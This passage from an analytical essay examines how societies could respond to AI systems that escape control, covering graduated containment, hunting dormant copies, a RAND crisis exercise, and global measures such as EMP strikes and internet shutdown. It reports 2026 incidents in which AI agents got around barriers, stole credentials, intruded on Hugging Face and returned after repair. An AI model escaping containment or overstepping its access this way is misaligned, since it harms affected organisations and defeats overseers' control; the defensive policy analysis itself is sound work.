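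The adversarial half has a bigger problem because it assigns the slower response to the opponent that can adapt. Such an opponent could use the time between steps to do so, as the bacteria did. Gruetzemacher's own table suggests a partial answer. A newly escaped system is briefly vulnerable because it still relies on computers that people can identify. The early, local measures should therefore be automatic for both kinds of incident, and only measures that affect other people's infrastructure should require authorisation.

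A graduated response may also have few intermediate steps. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too large for one data centre would rarely involve just two or three, so responders might have to go straight from a local shutdown to a very broad one. Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach.

### Neutralising the threat before relaxing containment

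Containment stops an AI system from operating freely but may leave copies of it intact. If people restore the networks while copies remain, they return to the situation before containment, except that the system may have learned from its first attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore makes neutralisation a separate step that must be completed before people relax containment.

After an accident, containment may only require switching off whatever allowed the AI systems to coordinate. Computers could then restart in a limited "safe mode" while technicians check them. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies, and responders would have to find all of them, because any that survived could start the system again. If there are 500 copies and a search has an independent 99% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. With a 99.99% chance per copy, it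 is about 95%.

Nobody could be sure afterwards that the search had succeeded. Gruetzemacher notes that the safest options are to replace the affected equipment or leave some containment in place indefinitely, but thinks people would be unlikely to choose either unless the damage had been close to existential. Officials would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept while the shutdown itself was doing harm.

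### Telling an accident from an attack

The framework works only if responders know which kind of incident they face. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency" that tested a related decision. Across four runs starting in spring 2025, 50 participants, including 17 current or former US government officials, played the senior members of the National Security Council.

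In the first part, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

In the first part, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on who or what was behind the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. Preparing for a fight with China would have made that cooperation very difficult.

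Participants also asked for a way to find out whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on purpose. The exercise doesn't show how long this would take, because the organisers wrote the answer into the script. The real incidents of 2026 give a better idea. When Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used or who had sent them. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Even though the two companies were cooperating, they didn't find the connection until 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials.

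Judging what a system was trying to do took even longer. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept stating that they were in a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. Anthropic needed more than a month to revise its view even with access to the transcripts and the models, so a government facing an unknown system could hardly judge that system's aims in hours.

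The OpenAI agents don't fit neatly into either category. They had no apparent aim of escaping human control, but they worked around barriers and came back after the first repair. Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases overlap.

The first response therefore has to make sense whatever the cause. Participants in the exercise called such measures "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But participants thought the US government had little ability to shut down such machines selectively.

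International communication would also help, whatever the cause. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. A government could use such a channel to warn that an attack on its own networks had come from an uncontrolled system, before the other side assumed the worst. The other government would still have to believe the warning, and a country that had launched a deliberate attack would have reason to say the same.

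### Measures with global reach

If an AI system had already spread around the world, local isolation would not be enough. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND paper, examined three measures that the US might be able to take quickly and alone:

| Measure | Main assumptions | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | The pulses disable the electronics the AI needs; enough suitable weapons exist; the AI loses more than humanity does; other nuclear powers do not retaliate | Loss of electricity and communications, and nuclear war |
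| Shutdown of the global internet | One government can quickly control organisations in many countries; the AI cannot find other connections | Disruption of finance, public safety and industrial control |
| AI tools sent against the rogue AI | The tools are effective against a capable opponent and remain under control | Another AI system out of control |

An electromagnetic pulse can induce damaging voltages in electronic equipment. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce more than 75% of the maximum field strength over only about 100,000 km². Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The result would still be highly uncertain because buildings weaken the pulse and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The power grid that people depend on,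 however, is vulnerable.

Unless the US had credibly explained its intentions beforehand, nuclear weapons disabling other countries' infrastructure would look to those countries like the start of a nuclear attack, and they might respond with their own weapons. The measure could therefore create a second existential threat. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold.

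An internet shutdown would be less destructive but probably incomplete, because the internet has no central switch. Its networks connect through more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as private and satellite links. Many of the organisations involved are outside the US. Vermeer also doubts that a capable AI would depend on the systems that make the internet convenient for people. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

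Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool but calls the idea speculative. One kind would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, and the other would hunt for the system and delete it. The Welchia worm, which removed the Blaster worm but overloaded networks, is a crude forerunner of both. Gruetzemacher adds that the second kind would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, and thinks such tools would be more useful for neutralising a system that is already contained than for containing one.

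Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Countries need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice is risky and probably insufficient. Since good countermeasures are lacking, the top priority is to prevent such a crisis.

These conclusions apply to the worst case. Vermeer excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says they would probably be better where people can identify specific targets.

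### Whether preparing a response is worthwhile

Vermeer's findings support the view that only prevention can work. An AI system capable enough to spread worldwide might also be able to foresee every countermeasure, and each global measure would do enormous harm even if it succeeded. Preparing a response could make matters worse by encouraging developers to take more risks, as Scott Sagan argued about backups in general. On this view, money spent on shutdown plans would do more good if developers used it for safer models and better isolation.

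Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, accepts that no response can help once regaining control is impossible, but argues that societies can make that situation less likely. For example, they could require physical, human-controlled shutdown switches for energy infrastructure and cryptographic authorisation built into the hardware of autonomous machines. These are structural constraints, so on this point he wants much the same thing as the supporters of prevention.

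Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and electricity for a shutdown. The shutdown would then do less harm, so a lower probability of danger would be enough to justify it. He hopes these preparations would also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. Deterrence is the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on how such a system would weigh its chances.

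The dispute is largely about how many escapes a response could stop. Let s be the share that no response could stop, and e the chance that a well-prepared response stops any of the others. If all escapes would do equal harm, preparation prevents a fraction

(1 − s) × e

of the total. With e at 80%, this is 40% if s is one half, but only 4% if s is 95%. Halving the number of escapes through prevention would avoid half the harm in either case. Preparation is therefore most valuable if many escapes involve systems that are capable enough to get out but not to resist for long.

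The 2026 incidents were of this kind. Stopping test runs, replacing credentials and rebuilding computers ended OpenAI's incident, and stopping earlier would have prevented the intrusion. The incidents are also evidence against relying on prevention alone, since two of the best-resourced developers failed to keep their models isolated. But they provide little evidence about s for future systems, because the incidents that people can learn from are also the ones that were easiest to contain, and s will probably rise as models become more capable.

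In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a case for response that does not depend on extreme scenarios. He expects damaging AI accidents to become normal as companies add autonomous agents to already complex, closely connected systems. A country that recovers well from them could gain more from AI in the long run than one that developed it first. In a survey he cites, only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. His argument justifies preparing for frequent, limited incidents, but not the cost of preparing to switch off a country's electricity.

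Some preparations are worthwhile under almost any estimate of s. A developer can rehearse stopping every copy of a model. Such a rehearsal might have revealed the version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July. Companies can have an AI model ready for investigations, and governments can agree in advance whom to call. These measures cost little compared with training a leading model, and developers can test them without putting anyone else at risk.
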